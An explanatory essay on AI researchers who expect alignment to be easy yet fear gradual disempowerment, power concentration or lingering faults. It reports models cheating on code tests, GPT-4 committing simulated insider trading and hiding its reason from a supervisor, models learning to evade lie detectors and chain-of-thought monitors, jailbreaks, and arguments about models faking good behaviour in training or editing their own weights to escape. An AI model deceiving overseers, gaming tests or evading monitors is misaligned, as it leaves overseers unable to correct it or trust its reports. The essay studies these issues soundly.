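# Researchers who expect AI alignment to be easy but still fear gradual or structural failure

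## Who expects alignment to be easy and still fears failure?

AI alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. For most of the 2010s, many people who worked with AI thought that humanity might have to solve this problem at the first attempt or face extinction, according to Transformer's early 2026 news article *No, alignment isn't solved*. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of human writing, have since changed many people's minds. Some researchers, called "alignment optimists" below, now expect that gradual improvements to present training methods will be enough for alignment. But several of them are not at all optimistic about what companies, governments and individuals will do with AI systems that behave as told.

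In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* (November 2025), Adrià Garriga-Alonso expected alignment to be easy but still saw some risk of failure. He had worked at the AI safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, and he argued that developers were already getting models that try to do what developers want. The older theory of AI risk predicts that a model under heavy pressure to score well on a stand-in for human wishes will come to value the wrong things. Garriga-Alonso had instead seen models get better at following developers' intentions as that pressure increased. He said he was fairly but not fully convinced, asked readers for counter-evidence, and still wanted people to take the obvious precautions. He quit his job in AI safety a month later because, he told Transformer, there was "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work.

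The essay ends with a list of problems that he thinks deserve the attention this frees. He wants factory farming to end soon and not spread, and he wants digital minds to fare well. He calls both issues s-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale. He wants nobody to become "God-Emperor Forever", a ruler whom no one can ever remove. He fears that economic incentives could destroy everything of value, though he thinks markets have served people remarkably well so far. He asks what will give people meaning once they no longer work, and says he does not want to be a housecat. He also lists bioterrorism as a threat to human survival.

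He mentions most of these items without arguing for them, and he does not fear them equally. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that misuse does not strike him as so bad and that language models do not yet help bioterrorists much. He leaves out health and poverty because he thinks economic growth will take care of both, provided that the distribution of power after advanced AI goes well. If it goes badly, he thinks the sick and the poor are lost anyway. So the good future he describes depends heavily on who ends up in charge, which training a model well does not determine.

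### The terms and the fears

The word "alignment" does not specify whose intentions an AI system should follow. In a 2023 profile of the researcher Jan Leike, TIME described the field as the attempt to make AI systems behave as their creators intend. But a system's creators are not its users, and most of the people it affects are neither. Intent alignment is the narrower property that a system tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good for others. A model that drafts persuasive letters at a swindler's request has this property. Garriga-Alonso's thesis is about intent alignment, specifically with the developer's intent, which he notes usually but not always includes the user's.

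Controllability is how reliably people can shape, correct or stop a system's behaviour through training, instructions or direct intervention. It is separate from alignment, because a system with bad aims may be easy to switch off, while one with excellent aims may resist its makers' attempts to change them.

The optimism began mainly with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across a huge body of text (pretraining). They then show people pairs of the model's answers and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second program to predict human approval, and adjust the model over many rounds so that its answers score well with that program. Leopold Aschenbrenner, in *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), granted that this worked pretty well for the models of the day. He expected it to fail for superhuman models,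 since people cannot reliably judge work that is beyond them.

Developers have since added other sources of reward. A second model can grade answers against written principles, such as the "constitution" that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. An automatic check can reward the model for achieving a result, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Such checks can lead to reward hacking, in which the model scores well without doing the task the developer intended.

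Misuse is harm that people direct an AI to do. In a structural failure, competition, institutions or the distribution of power produce the bad outcome, even though nobody directs an AI to cause harm and every AI does its job. Garriga-Alonso's permanent ruler falls somewhere between the two. One person gives the orders, but that person can become a permanent ruler only if power is already concentrated among very few people.

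Four fears recur among the researchers discussed below. One is that competition will gradually weaken oversight, the human and automated checking of what AI systems do. Another is that controllable AI will concentrate power. A third is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation. The fourth, more technical fear is that a few faults, such as dishonesty, may survive every round of improvement and matter more as people trust the systems with more.

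### Three groups

Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose hold the views closest to Garriga-Alonso's. Both expect alignment to be easy, chiefly because developers can directly rewrite a model's inner workings, which nobody can do with a human. Pope was a doctoral student in computer science in February 2024, when Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* profiled him. In 2019 he thought the default path of AI development was likely to end poorly, and he chose his graduate programme to work on alignment. One of his early projects there examined how tiny changes to a film review could change whether a language program classified it as favourable, and working on real systems made him less afraid.

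By 2024 Pope put the probability of what he called "pure AI doom" below 1%. He worried more about social harms. AI could make censorship more effective, and it could cause a "values lock-in", in which social progress stops. He also thought the public worried too little about the over-centralization of AI resources. Both his optimism and these fears come from his belief that AI is much easier to control than people are, since that would also make AI useful to censors.

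Jan Leike, Boaz Barak and David Dalrymple see good progress and unfinished work. Leike (2026), who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he had never been more optimistic about alignment, but that the problem remains unsolved. He says researchers are still working in "easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. Once models act in ways that people cannot follow, improving them will be like raising a score on a test that one can neither look at nor fully trust. He plans to build an AI researcher that is as good as his own team and trustworthy enough to take on that problem, rather than solve it directly. He adds that simple interventions now steer models so well that somebody could quite easily make an evil version of Claude with the same skills, a concern that bears on power as much as on safety.

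Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is less comfortable with the pace of progress. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Barak, 2026) plots his intuitions rather than data. One curve shows alignment improving as models become more capable, but too slowly for the rising stakes. He counts dishonesty, reward hacking and vulnerability to hostile inputs as unsolved. He also does not accept that current alignment is good enough for an automated researcher to take over the work, partly because companies will keep deploying AI in higher-stakes settings in the meantime.

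He is most critical of society, which he thinks is not ready for AI and shows no signs of getting ready. His concerns cover biological and cyber threats, economic disruption, international cooperation and the laws that would protect democracy. He considers this lack of readiness perhaps the best argument for a pause in AI development, but he does not endorse one because he thinks it is infeasible and doubts that governments would use the time wisely.

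Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, directed a research programme on safe AI at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body. He now thinks that leading models have good enough values for their further development to go well by default, a view similar to Garriga-Alonso's. He differs from Garriga-Alonso in two ways. In January 2026 he still described the remaining danger as unacceptable. He also said, in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, a written exchange with his critic Alfour, that he would not want AI with extreme powers of persuasion, or factories in which robots build robots, without a matching gain in robust morality, by which he meant that nobody could talk the models out of behaving well.

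Barak and Dalrymple want different things from alignment. Barak says he is working toward machines of faithful obedience, which have good values but do not habitually overrule the people they serve. In a mid-2026 interview for *Alignment with Awakening*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Dalrymple said that the time for training models to defer to human correction had passed and that developers should aim for independent moral judgement. A model that satisfied one of them might well alarm the other, so their agreement about progress in alignment is looser than it looks.

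David Duvenaud, Jan Kulveit, David Krueger and Andrew Critch argue that failure is possible even if alignment succeeds. Duvenaud is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and used to lead an alignment evaluation team at Anthropic. With Kulveit, Krueger and others, he wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, the 2025 paper that introduced the term for the slow loss of human influence; Garriga-Alonso cites it in his list. In Rob Wiblin's podcast interview with Duvenaud, recorded in August 2025, the claim is that competition could push humanity aside even if every AI faithfully follows its operators' goals. Duvenaud says Western states have treated their citizens well for two or three centuries because they needed them, and that AI could end that need.

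A researcher can argue that things could go wrong "even if alignment succeeds" without believing that it will. They may accept the premise because they believe it, or only to show that solving alignment would leave another problem unsolved. Duvenaud, Kulveit, Krueger and Critch can make this argument whatever they think about how hard alignment is. Counting them as alignment optimists because of it would be a mistake, and would make experts who expect alignment to be easy but are still deeply afraid seem more common than anyone has established.

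In *AI Survival Stories*, Herman Cappelen and colleagues (2026) classify the ways humanity might survive the arrival of powerful AI, and argue that these survival stories face different challenges and call for different responses. The same is true of these three positions. Garriga-Alonso concluded that he should stop doing alignment research. Barak reads the models fairly similarly but draws nearly the opposite lesson, and is trying to make alignment improve faster. Duvenaud's projects, which have little to do with the inside of a model, include an index to track how much agency people are losing and a proposal to treat the principles developers put into AI systems as seriously, both legally and socially, as national constitutions.

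Evidence also affects the three positions differently. An honest, obedient new model would strengthen Garriga-Alonso's case and shorten Barak's list of faults. It would not affect Duvenaud's argument, which already assumes such models.

Some well-known researchers fall just outside these groups. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models are pretty well aligned. He found it a close call whether he would rather trust the future to the considered values of one Claude model or to those of a median human, but he still considers alignment hard and unsolved. Stuart Russell, a professor of AI, thinks safe AI is possible but does not expect companies to build it without regulation. Transformer reports his view that they would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match what people accept from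 other sources of danger, such as nuclear reactors. Russell thinks the problem is solvable but may stay unsolved because of competition, whereas Pope worries about what happens after it is solved.

All of these people chose to publish, and people with an unusual combination of views have more reason to write an essay than people with a common one. Their essays show that some serious researchers hold this combination. To learn how many do, a survey would have to ask the same respondents how likely alignment is to succeed and how likely a catastrophe is if it succeeds.

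### How the view took shape

The fear of gradual failure predates the optimism about alignment. In 2019 Paul Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, published *What failure looks like*, an essay that describes a slower failure than one malicious machine taking the world by surprise. In its first part, machine learning makes it easy to pursue whatever people can measure, but what people really want is often hard to measure. Institutions come to pursue measures that drift away from human interests, and people gradually lose the ability to change course. The second part deals with systems that seek influence for themselves. Christiano presented both parts as what happens if researchers fail at intent alignment. Later writers kept his account of slow decline but did not assume that intent alignment had failed.

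Critch and Krueger raised this concern early, arguing in a long 2020 research agenda that getting one AI system to serve one person doesn't settle how multiple systems and multiple people are to live together. In 2021 Critch adapted Christiano's title for an essay on "multipolar failure", in which automated companies trade mostly with one another until human needs no longer steer the economy.

Optimism about the technical problem was meanwhile a minority view with a few able defenders. At the start of 2020, the Alignment Newsletter's *Why AI risk might be solved* summarised conversations with four researchers, including the newsletter's author, who expected AI safety to be solved "by default". John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (August 2020) put the chance of this at about 10%. In his scenario, a system trained on data without human labels first learns human values along with everything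 else. This was a conjecture at the time, but many optimists now say that some version of it happened in pretraining.

Leike was hopeful about alignment before most of the field was. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that his team's approach was "pretty likely going to work". One of his reasons was that judging work is often easier than producing it, so people could use AI to speed up alignment research and still check the results.

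The combination became a public position in the autumn of 2023. That September Pope won a first prize of $50,000 in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. His essay argued against the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which an AI's abilities suddenly spread to new fields while its behaviour departs from human values. Believers in the scenario often cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope replied that evolution's outcome had specific, mechanical causes, and that it is evidence about AI development only if the same causes apply there. Two months later he and Belrose published *AI is easy to control*, the founding essay of a small movement that called itself AI Optimism. They put the risk of an AI takeover at about 1%, a figure that Belrose later told a critic excludes misuse.

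Then, for several months in 2025, alignment seemed to get worse. Developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, and several of the resulting models behaved badly. Leike recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on the tests for its own code and that OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. Early versions of Claude Opus 4 deceived at record rates in evaluations. Leike grew nervous enough to write a memo to his colleagues at Anthropic.

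Leike now says the memo did not age well. Anthropic measures alignment with automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke bad behaviour in another and a third model grades the outcome. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better on these audits than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better still in November. Leike calls the measure very imperfect, and Anthropic is using it to assess its own products, although he reports similar gains for OpenAI's and Google's models. The reversal still matters for the history because it came after a real scare. Leike had written about how the optimistic story might fail before the results improved.

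Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger both published essays in the same month that Opus 4.5 appeared. They agreed about the models that existed then, but not about what would come next. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a 2026 essay, lowers its author's earlier estimate of the danger because of how language models turned out. It still guesses that only 10% to 20% of the work of alignment is done, and does not expect the field to finish in time.

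### Dalrymple's change of estimate

No one changed their mind more than Dalrymple, who describes the change in unusual detail in a January 2026 dialogue, Vals and davidad's *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, and again in the mid-2026 podcast interview. At eight, he read Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and concluded that very intelligent machines would also be very wise. Around 2012, he was telling an online forum that AI risk did not worry him. He later retracted those comments and is now tempted to withdraw the retraction.

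In the dialogue, he dates his alarm to the period after AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. In the interview, he blames its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which started with no human games and became stronger than the version that had learned from them. He reasoned that if a program could become so skilled without drawing on human culture, a machine could also acquire dangerous skills without any wisdom. He then turned to containment. His programme at ARIA treated powerful AI rather like uranium, as something unsafe that engineers could use inside a strong vessel, letting out only products that came with a mathematical proof of their safety.

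Meanwhile, he questioned each new language model to find out whether it was getting wiser. He judged that the models from GPT-2 to OpenAI's o3 were not, but in 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 seemed to him to be moving in the right direction. He explains this by arguing that pretraining on human literature already gives a model a fair idea of what goodness is, so later training only has to move it further in the same direction. In the dialogue he calls this being "in the right basin", meaning that development from here tends to lead toward good values. He does not think this progress is automatic, and in the interview he rated two later Claude models, Opus 4.7 and 4.8, as steps in the wrong direction.

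Transformer reports that in January 2026 he cut his estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming alignment research makes no further progress. By the middle of the year he was saying less than 5%. An AI-written introduction to the podcast episode puts his 2022 estimate in the seventies, so it may have fallen further than the January announcement suggests.

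Published research supports part of his change of view. He cites the finding that a model trained to write insecure computer code may also begin to praise Hitler, which suggests that good and bad conduct lie along a single line inside the model. If so, a misaligned system would tend to show signs of its misalignment. But he told The Cognitive Revolution that he gives this evidence less weight than his own impressions from talking to the models. He also believes that there are moral truths and that wisdom is the ability to perceive them. Readers who do not share that philosophy, or who suspect that a model trained on human writing will sound wise whatever its aims, have good reason to change their views less than he did.

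Dalrymple was still worried about the world despite his lower estimate. *Humanity 'may not have time' to prepare for risks posed by AI* (Milmo, 2026), a *Guardian* report published on 5 January 2026, quoted him as the source of its headline warning. The episode notes of The Cognitive Revolution divide his remaining 5% into five ways for things to go wrong. He could be mistaken about the wisdom of AI systems, or two strong and violent coalitions could go to war. The other three are a catastrophic biological attack, a military first strike with an untested AI weapon, and competition for land between solar farms and food crops. None of these three requires an AI that disobeys.

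### The stated probabilities

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability of an AI catastrophe. The table lists the figures given by the researchers above and, for comparison, by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research.

| Person | Date | Probability | Outcome counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belrose and Pope | November 2023 | about 1% | AI takeover; leaves out misuse | *AI is easy to control* |
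| Pope | February 2024 | under 1% | "pure AI doom" | Oregon State University |
| Duvenaud | August 2025 | 70–80% by 2100 | destruction of much of what humanity values | Wiblin |
| Dalrymple | before January 2026 | 40–50% | human extinction caused by AI | Transformer |
| Dalrymple | January 2026 | 5–8% | the same, with no further progress on alignment | Transformer |
| Dalrymple | mid-2026 | under 5% | "doom", including misuse and war | The Cognitive Revolution |
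| Amodei | reported early 2026 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | Transformer |
| Greenblatt | reported early 2026 | 7% | existential catastrophe from misalignment, if there is political will for coordination and heavy investment in safety | Transformer |

Averaging the figures in this column would be misleading because they cover different things. Greenblatt's 7% assumes that people try hard to reduce the risk, and he thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard they try, so the figure is more a target than a forecast. Pope's figure covers only "pure AI doom", which excludes nearly everything he says he fears, such as a regime using obedient AI to freeze social progress. It could be exactly right even if the century went very badly by his own standards.

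Dalrymple's figure and Duvenaud's differ partly because the two men count different outcomes. When asked about gradual disempowerment, Dalrymple called it "100% inevitable" for biological humans and not necessarily bad. He said that power is not what makes a human life go well. In the January dialogue, he had gone further and described lasting human control of the future as something to avoid. His estimate therefore doesn't include a world in which people live comfortably but decide nothing. Duvenaud counts the loss of much of what humanity values, and he wants something like existing humans to decide what becomes of the future.

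Duvenaud's 70–80% estimate is for an outcome, whatever its cause, so it does not show how high his estimate would be if he knew that alignment would succeed. He was also frank with Wiblin about the weakest part of his economic argument. Asked why the human owners of AI would not grow rich on its profits, he said he had no conclusive account of how people would lose even a small permanent share, and that they might plausibly keep one. But he felt sure that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

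## Why do they think current training makes models controllable?

Pope and Belrose base their figure of about 1% on a comparison with people. They argue that people influence one another fairly well with poor tools, and that developers have far better tools for influencing an AI. Other optimists put more weight on what models learn from human writing, on using each model to check its successor, or on the chance to learn from mistakes. A reader can accept any one of these arguments without accepting the others.

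### More levers than anyone has over a person

Pope divides the ways of controlling a mind into prompting, training and direct intervention on thinking. Prompting changes what someone perceives to change what they do, and includes offers, threats, arguments and emotional appeals. Training changes how someone learns, as parents, schools and propagandists try to do. People rarely intervene directly on each other's thinking, and their methods are crude when they do, such as getting somebody drunk to make them more agreeable.

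Pope thinks all three work better on an AI. A developer controls everything a language model reads, can try out many prompts without the model knowing, and can lie to it or threaten it without consequences. In training, the developer picks the data, sets the exact reward for each action and tests the result in millions of situations, which no parent can do. Developers also routinely alter a model's inner workings, which Pope compares to an employer wiring up a worker's brain to make them more devoted to the job.

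Pope expects the advantage to grow, because research on controlling AI is cheaper and more repeatable than research on controlling people. An experimenter can restore a model to its exact starting state, change one thing and run the test again. A method that works on one copy works on every copy, so $50 million spent on perfect control of one AI would pay for itself, unlike the same sum spent on one person. He grants that people have had millennia of practice at controlling each other, but in 2023 he thought it plausible that GPT-4 was already about as controllable as a human.

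Pope and Belrose call AIs "white boxes", meaning that developers can see and change everything inside them. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that there is a huge gap between having a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and understanding what happens inside it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as brains do, gives an example in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). It might take decades of work to explain satisfactorily why a language model answers "apple" rather than "banana", whereas an aeroplane's designers can probably explain quite soon why it tends to pitch left in thin air.

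Byrnes is right that this does not settle the matter. Developers can adjust a weight without understanding it. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, calculates which small change to each weight would improve the model's score and makes it. Nobody can do this to a brain. But gradient descent improves whatever score the developers have chosen, so their ignorance of the model's workings matters most when a model can score well while behaving badly.

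Another critic told Pope that an AI could use these methods too. A capable AI with privileged access to its own computer could edit its code and weights or hide the evidence, while no human prisoner can operate on their own brain. Pope replied that only a captive needs to escape, so the example shows how much more confined AIs are than people. He agreed that AIs would be better than people at controlling themselves and other AIs. His reply works well for a model that cannot access its own weights, but it gives no reason to think developers would keep their advantage once a model could.

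Byrnes has a more basic objection. He expects the most powerful future AI to keep learning as it thinks, as people do. Someone who spends ten minutes on a hard scientific question ends with a slightly different brain, and what they work out in the first five minutes helps them in the next five. Today's language models do not change their weights while they work, so an experimenter can test the same model twice. Experiments on a system that kept learning would be open to question as soon as it read something new. Controlling its inputs would also help less, since it could reach new ideas by thinking alone.

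Byrnes applies the same point to Pope and Belrose's claim that if an AI were secretly planning to kill someone, gradient descent would detect this and repurpose the circuitry behind the plot for something more useful. He answers that a person can have a secret desire for years, and think millions of other thoughts, without the brain overwriting it. He suspects that brains update desires with a much cruder process than gradient descent, and that an AI built like a brain would too.

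Belrose replied that developers could include the learning in the experiment by letting the AI learn for a while in different environments and watching what happens. She denied that the case depends on future AI resembling a language model, and said it holds as long as developers can optimise the system's internals directly. Byrnes worries less about what an AI learns from one newspaper than about what it learns over years on the job. He expects companies to want capable generalists that learn each new trade as they go, as a start-up founder does, which gives their values time to shift. A later announcement, *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, says that recent progress in AI does not resolve the problem.

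Much of this dispute is about what developers will build. Byrnes says many of the optimistic claims seem plausible if future AI is trained basically as language models are, though he also finds many of the pessimistic ones plausible. Belrose's proposal to test systems as they learn is sensible, but a trial lasting weeks provides little evidence about a system that will keep learning for years.

### Instructions and jailbreaks

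The best evidence for the power of prompting comes from a simulation of insider trading. Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, had GPT-4 play a trading agent at an imaginary firm. *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* reproduces an exchange in which one colleague tells the agent that a merger will be announced within hours and warns of the risk of insider trading. Another says that everyone is counting on the agent. The model buys the shares and later hides its real reason from its supervisor.

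The experimenters also varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation starts. The rate of misconduct fell to nearly 0% when these instructions strongly discouraged it and rose to nearly 100% when they strongly encouraged it. Garriga-Alonso had not expected the results to support his view so neatly. He thinks the model had guessed that its managers wanted the trade and the cover-up but preferred not to say so, and that it stopped once it was told plainly what was not allowed. He expects more capable models to make fewer such mistakes.

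The result shows that a clear instruction can override pressure from colleagues, at least in one imaginary firm. But someone had to anticipate insider trading to forbid it. Without that instruction, the model guessed what its employers wanted, which led it to break the law and deceive one of them. The 100% figure also weakens the hope that models are good as well as obedient, because the model committed the offence almost every time when the instructions favoured it.

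Users can exploit this responsiveness with jailbreaks, which are messages written to make a model ignore its developer's restrictions. Pope does not count jailbreaks as evidence that AI is hard to control, because the developer applies one control technique, the user applies another, and the model usually follows the more recent one. He compares this to ping-pong, where nobody would conclude from the ball's changes of direction that balls are hard to control. Sam Marks, an AI safety researcher, objected that the developer wanted a model that would never produce racist abuse, whatever the input, and has failed if a little pressure from a user can make the model produce it.

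Pope is right that jailbreaks do not show a model pursuing its own aims. But Marks's description matters more to anyone who relies on the developer's safeguards, including everyone worried about misuse.

Garriga-Alonso thinks that jailbreaks confuse a model about how to weigh helpfulness against harm, and he expects them to fade as models improve. He cites *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, Mckenzie and Hollinsworth, 2025), a study from his former employer, FAR.AI. The researchers attacked models of many sizes to see whether size alone protects them. The models had to classify texts, for example as spam or not spam. The researchers chose classification because it has a clear right answer (*Does robustness improve with scale*, an earlier account of the project).

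Without explicit safety training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Adversarial training helped. In this method, researchers look for inputs that fool the model, add them to its training data and repeat the process. According to *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, enough rounds brought the success rate of attacks below 5% for models of every size. In one comparison, a small amount of adversarial training cut an attack's success rate from 50% to less than 10%, when the attack used a millionth of the computation spent on pretraining. The training also protected models against a stronger version of the same attack. Larger models needed fewer rounds than small ones to become equally robust, but more computation.

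Howe and colleagues still found that attacks scaled faster than adversarial training for all the models they studied, although they think that larger, adversarially trained models might favour the defence in the long run. Garriga-Alonso calls the outcome "basically a wash". That is a fair summary, but it does not support his expectation that jailbreaks will go away as models become more capable. The models became robust because people worked to make them robust. Deciding whether a message is spam is also much simpler than deciding, halfway through a long conversation, whether a request is dangerous.

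### Training against a lie detector

Researchers have more thoroughly tested Pope's third lever, direct access to a model's internals. A simple program can often detect from a model's internal activity whether the model is lying. Developers would like to use such a detector in training, but a model can pass it either by no longer lying or by learning to tell lies that the detector misses.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, built about 65,000 examples to test whether training with a lie detector makes a model honest or teaches it to evade the detector. Each example gives a chatbot some facts and a user's question, with one true answer and one false one. In one example, an app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the company's chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened lately. The researchers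 trained a detector on 5% of the examples and used it to help label the rest.

Cundy and Gleave deliberately made undetected lying the most rewarding option for the model. Their simulated labellers valued a truthful answer at 1, a lie that the detector caught at −1, and a lie that it missed at 2. The chance that a labeller prefers a lie of value R to the truth is e^R / (e^R + e^1), which is about 73% for an undetected lie. For a detected lie the formula gives about 12%, though Cundy and Gleave put it at 5%.

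They compared two training methods. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and learns which score well. In DPO, it learns only from ready-made pairs of answers, so it has less chance to discover new ways of lying. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Training method | Share of lies the detector catches | Share of the trained model's answers that are lies |
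|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the rate of lying jumped above 85% once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies. With DPO, it stayed below 25% for realistic detectors. When the detector caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty for drifting away from the original model pushed the rate of lying towards zero, while with a weak penalty about 90% of answers were undetected lies. Many of the dishonest models' lies still scored higher on the detector than true answers did, so a stricter threshold would have caught them but would also have raised more false alarms.

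Garriga-Alonso describes the study as cutting lies from 25% to 5%, with a detector that kept working throughout reinforcement learning, and adds, "Surely it can't be this easy?!" But Cundy and Gleave stress that the outcome can go either way, and they used the detector only to label the examples. During GRPO, the model learned from a second program that imitated those labels. Their experiment therefore does not show that a detector keeps working when a model is continuously learning to beat it. Garriga-Alonso has said that the paper made him much less worried about training on a model's internals, but the results support that only under certain conditions. Lying stayed fairly rare if the detector caught about 90% of lies or more, if the training method left little room for exploration, or if a strong penalty kept the model close to an honest original.

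The experiment was also small and artificial. Its main model had eight billion parameters and had learned to be honest in earlier training. Only an answer that directly contradicted the facts in the prompt counted as a lie, which leaves out most ways to mislead. Cundy and Gleave are unsure what would happen with larger models. Detectors become more accurate as models grow, but larger models may need fewer examples to learn how to evade them. Developers also now use weaker penalties for drift when they train models to reason. Cundy and Gleave cite Bowen Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model for writing down plans to cheat on its tasks. The model's written reasoning then stopped setting off the monitor.

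### Values learned from human text

According to Transformer, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun were debating in 2019 whether AI could ever understand human values. The leading method then was trial and error in simulated worlds, and nobody had an obvious way to teach such a system what people care about. Pretraining on human writing later produced models that, in Garriga-Alonso's words, understand human values "fairly innately". Dario Amodei also says that models inherit a wide range of humanlike motivations from pretraining.

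Garriga-Alonso's evidence for this is how well developers can now train models on written principles, with little human data. This sounded crazy to him at first, and he concludes that it works only because pretraining has already given the model a large and well-defined concept of good. He also thinks that bad behaviour will stay recognisable, because a misbehaving model is acting out a character from its training text, which contains no real superintelligence to copy.

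Marks accepts that an AI should have little trouble imitating human judgements of value. He worries about what later training rewards, because people reward answers that look good to them, and those answers are not always good. Suppose a model knows that its evaluators press a thumbs-up button when they are happy, and the two always go together during training. Marks does not think it obvious whether the model would come to value the happiness or the button. If the reward consistently favours fooling the evaluators, a good understanding of human values will not stop the model from learning to do so, just as it does not stop a successful swindler.

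Hubinger raises a related objection in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, though he shares some of the optimism about pretraining. In early 2024 he estimated a 5–10% chance that pretraining alone would cause catastrophic misalignment, and by November 2025 he had lowered that to 1–5%. He argues that a system trained purely to predict text should remain a predictor, without goals of its own.

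He is more concerned about the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards. His largest estimate in early 2024, 20–25%, was for training on long tasks that change the real world, such as running a company. An AI does well at such tasks by gathering resources, gaining influence and staying in operation. Until this stage, developers have mostly been drawing out characters already present in the pretrained model, but enough of this training may produce a system that consistently pursues long-term goals of its own. Such a system has a reason to behave well during training, because doing so keeps developers from changing its goals. Once it behaves well for that reason, training that rewards only results no longer corrects those goals.

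Garriga-Alonso replied that most mathematically possible agents might reason in this way, but developers start with a model that thinks in human terms rather than picking an agent at random. He would bet that a model whose written principles include accepting correction will accept it. Hubinger answered that good tendencies from pretraining help only if they survive, and a tendency that reduces reward may not. Both accept that more reinforcement learning will make models more goal-directed, but they disagree about how much. Hubinger wrote that developers had so far done little training on long-term tasks in the real world. The good behaviour of 2025 models therefore reveals a lot about pretraining but very little about the danger that worries him most.

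### Each generation checks the next

A well-behaved model may not help if people cannot judge its successors. Pope and Belrose argue that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next, so this could continue indefinitely, even to very high levels of capability. Garriga-Alonso compares this to a proof by induction. The first case is a model that people can examine themselves and find to be aligned, for which he suggests Claude 3 Opus. Each aligned model then supervises the training of a slightly more capable one. The new model is less capable than its supervisor for most of its training, so the supervisor can instil good values early, and later training only has to preserve them.

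He cites an experiment on "sandwiching" as evidence that a weaker party can supervise a stronger one. People without expert knowledge answered difficult questions with the help of an unreliable AI, and together they did better than either did alone. Researchers who repeated part of the work think this happened because people and models were good at different things. In one task, participants had five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, too little time to read it. The AI could read the whole story but understood it less well. In one transcript, the AI gave a wrong answer, the participant asked for the passage that supported it, and the passage pointed to a different answer. People might not be able to correct an AI in this way if it were better than them at everything.

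Ryan Greenblatt thinks the optimists' argument works if each generation of AI can properly align the next. But developers might instead monitor a new model so heavily that it cannot cause a catastrophe, and get useful work out of it, without making it trustworthy. That would be valuable, but it would not carry over to the next generation. In Greenblatt's counterexample, every AI smarter than humans is secretly hostile and betrays people as soon as its tasks become too hard for them to check. Each earlier generation would have seemed to be under control. Marks said the step from one generation to the next was probably his biggest disagreement with Pope and Belrose, and that without a concrete plan for it, he could not accept a chance of failure below 1%.

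If each handover had a 1% chance of introducing a serious fault, and no later generation repaired any, the chance of at least one fault after 20 handovers would be about 18%. Garriga-Alonso would have to answer that later models would repair the faults. He does say that his view depends on values staying stable from one generation to the next.

Researchers also disagree about how much more capable each new model is than the one supervising it. Hubinger argues that AI capabilities grow exponentially, so this gap will keep widening. He cites AI companies' revenue and the length of the tasks that AI can complete, as measured by the research organisation METR. Another researcher replied that scores on combined benchmarks rise in a straight line, and that whether the gap seems to grow depends on the choice of units. Garriga-Alonso compared capability to loudness, which listeners hear rising in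 even steps as sound pressure multiplies. None of these measures shows how often an older model catches a newer one's faults, which is what the argument is about. Hubinger added that Anthropic still relied extensively on people to find alignment problems.

Leike's remark about "easy mode" applies most directly while people can still follow a model's work, because they can then test their methods against a correct answer. Hubinger thinks the hard part begins when they no longer have one, because a system smarter than its overseers may do things too complex for them to follow and make mistakes too subtle for them to notice. In November 2025 he thought developers had not really faced this problem yet. Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods for overseeing stronger models had worked better than he expected, but that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human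 ability.

Greenblatt's hopes depend on using models of roughly human ability to do a great deal of safety research quickly. In 2023 he put the risk of catastrophe from running huge numbers of such models at around 15% if developers carried on as they were. He also thought making the next step safe might take the equivalent of 300 of the best safety researchers working for 500 years. He was still somewhat optimistic, provided the world could delay for one to three years at the critical point.

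### Room for failure

Garriga-Alonso thinks humanity will have many attempts at aligning AI, rather than the single attempt assumed in older accounts of AI risk. He expects developers to respond to a misaligned model as engineers respond to a fallen bridge, by building the next one differently. He does not believe any single new model will be able to take over the world, because new models need a great deal of capital, they improve slowly during training, and progress from one to the next has been very smooth. Leike similarly argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve.

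Researchers can also deliberately train small or restricted models to misbehave, then test which remedies work. They call these models "model organisms", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology. Hubinger favours this approach because researchers know what is wrong with such a model and can tell whether they have fixed it.

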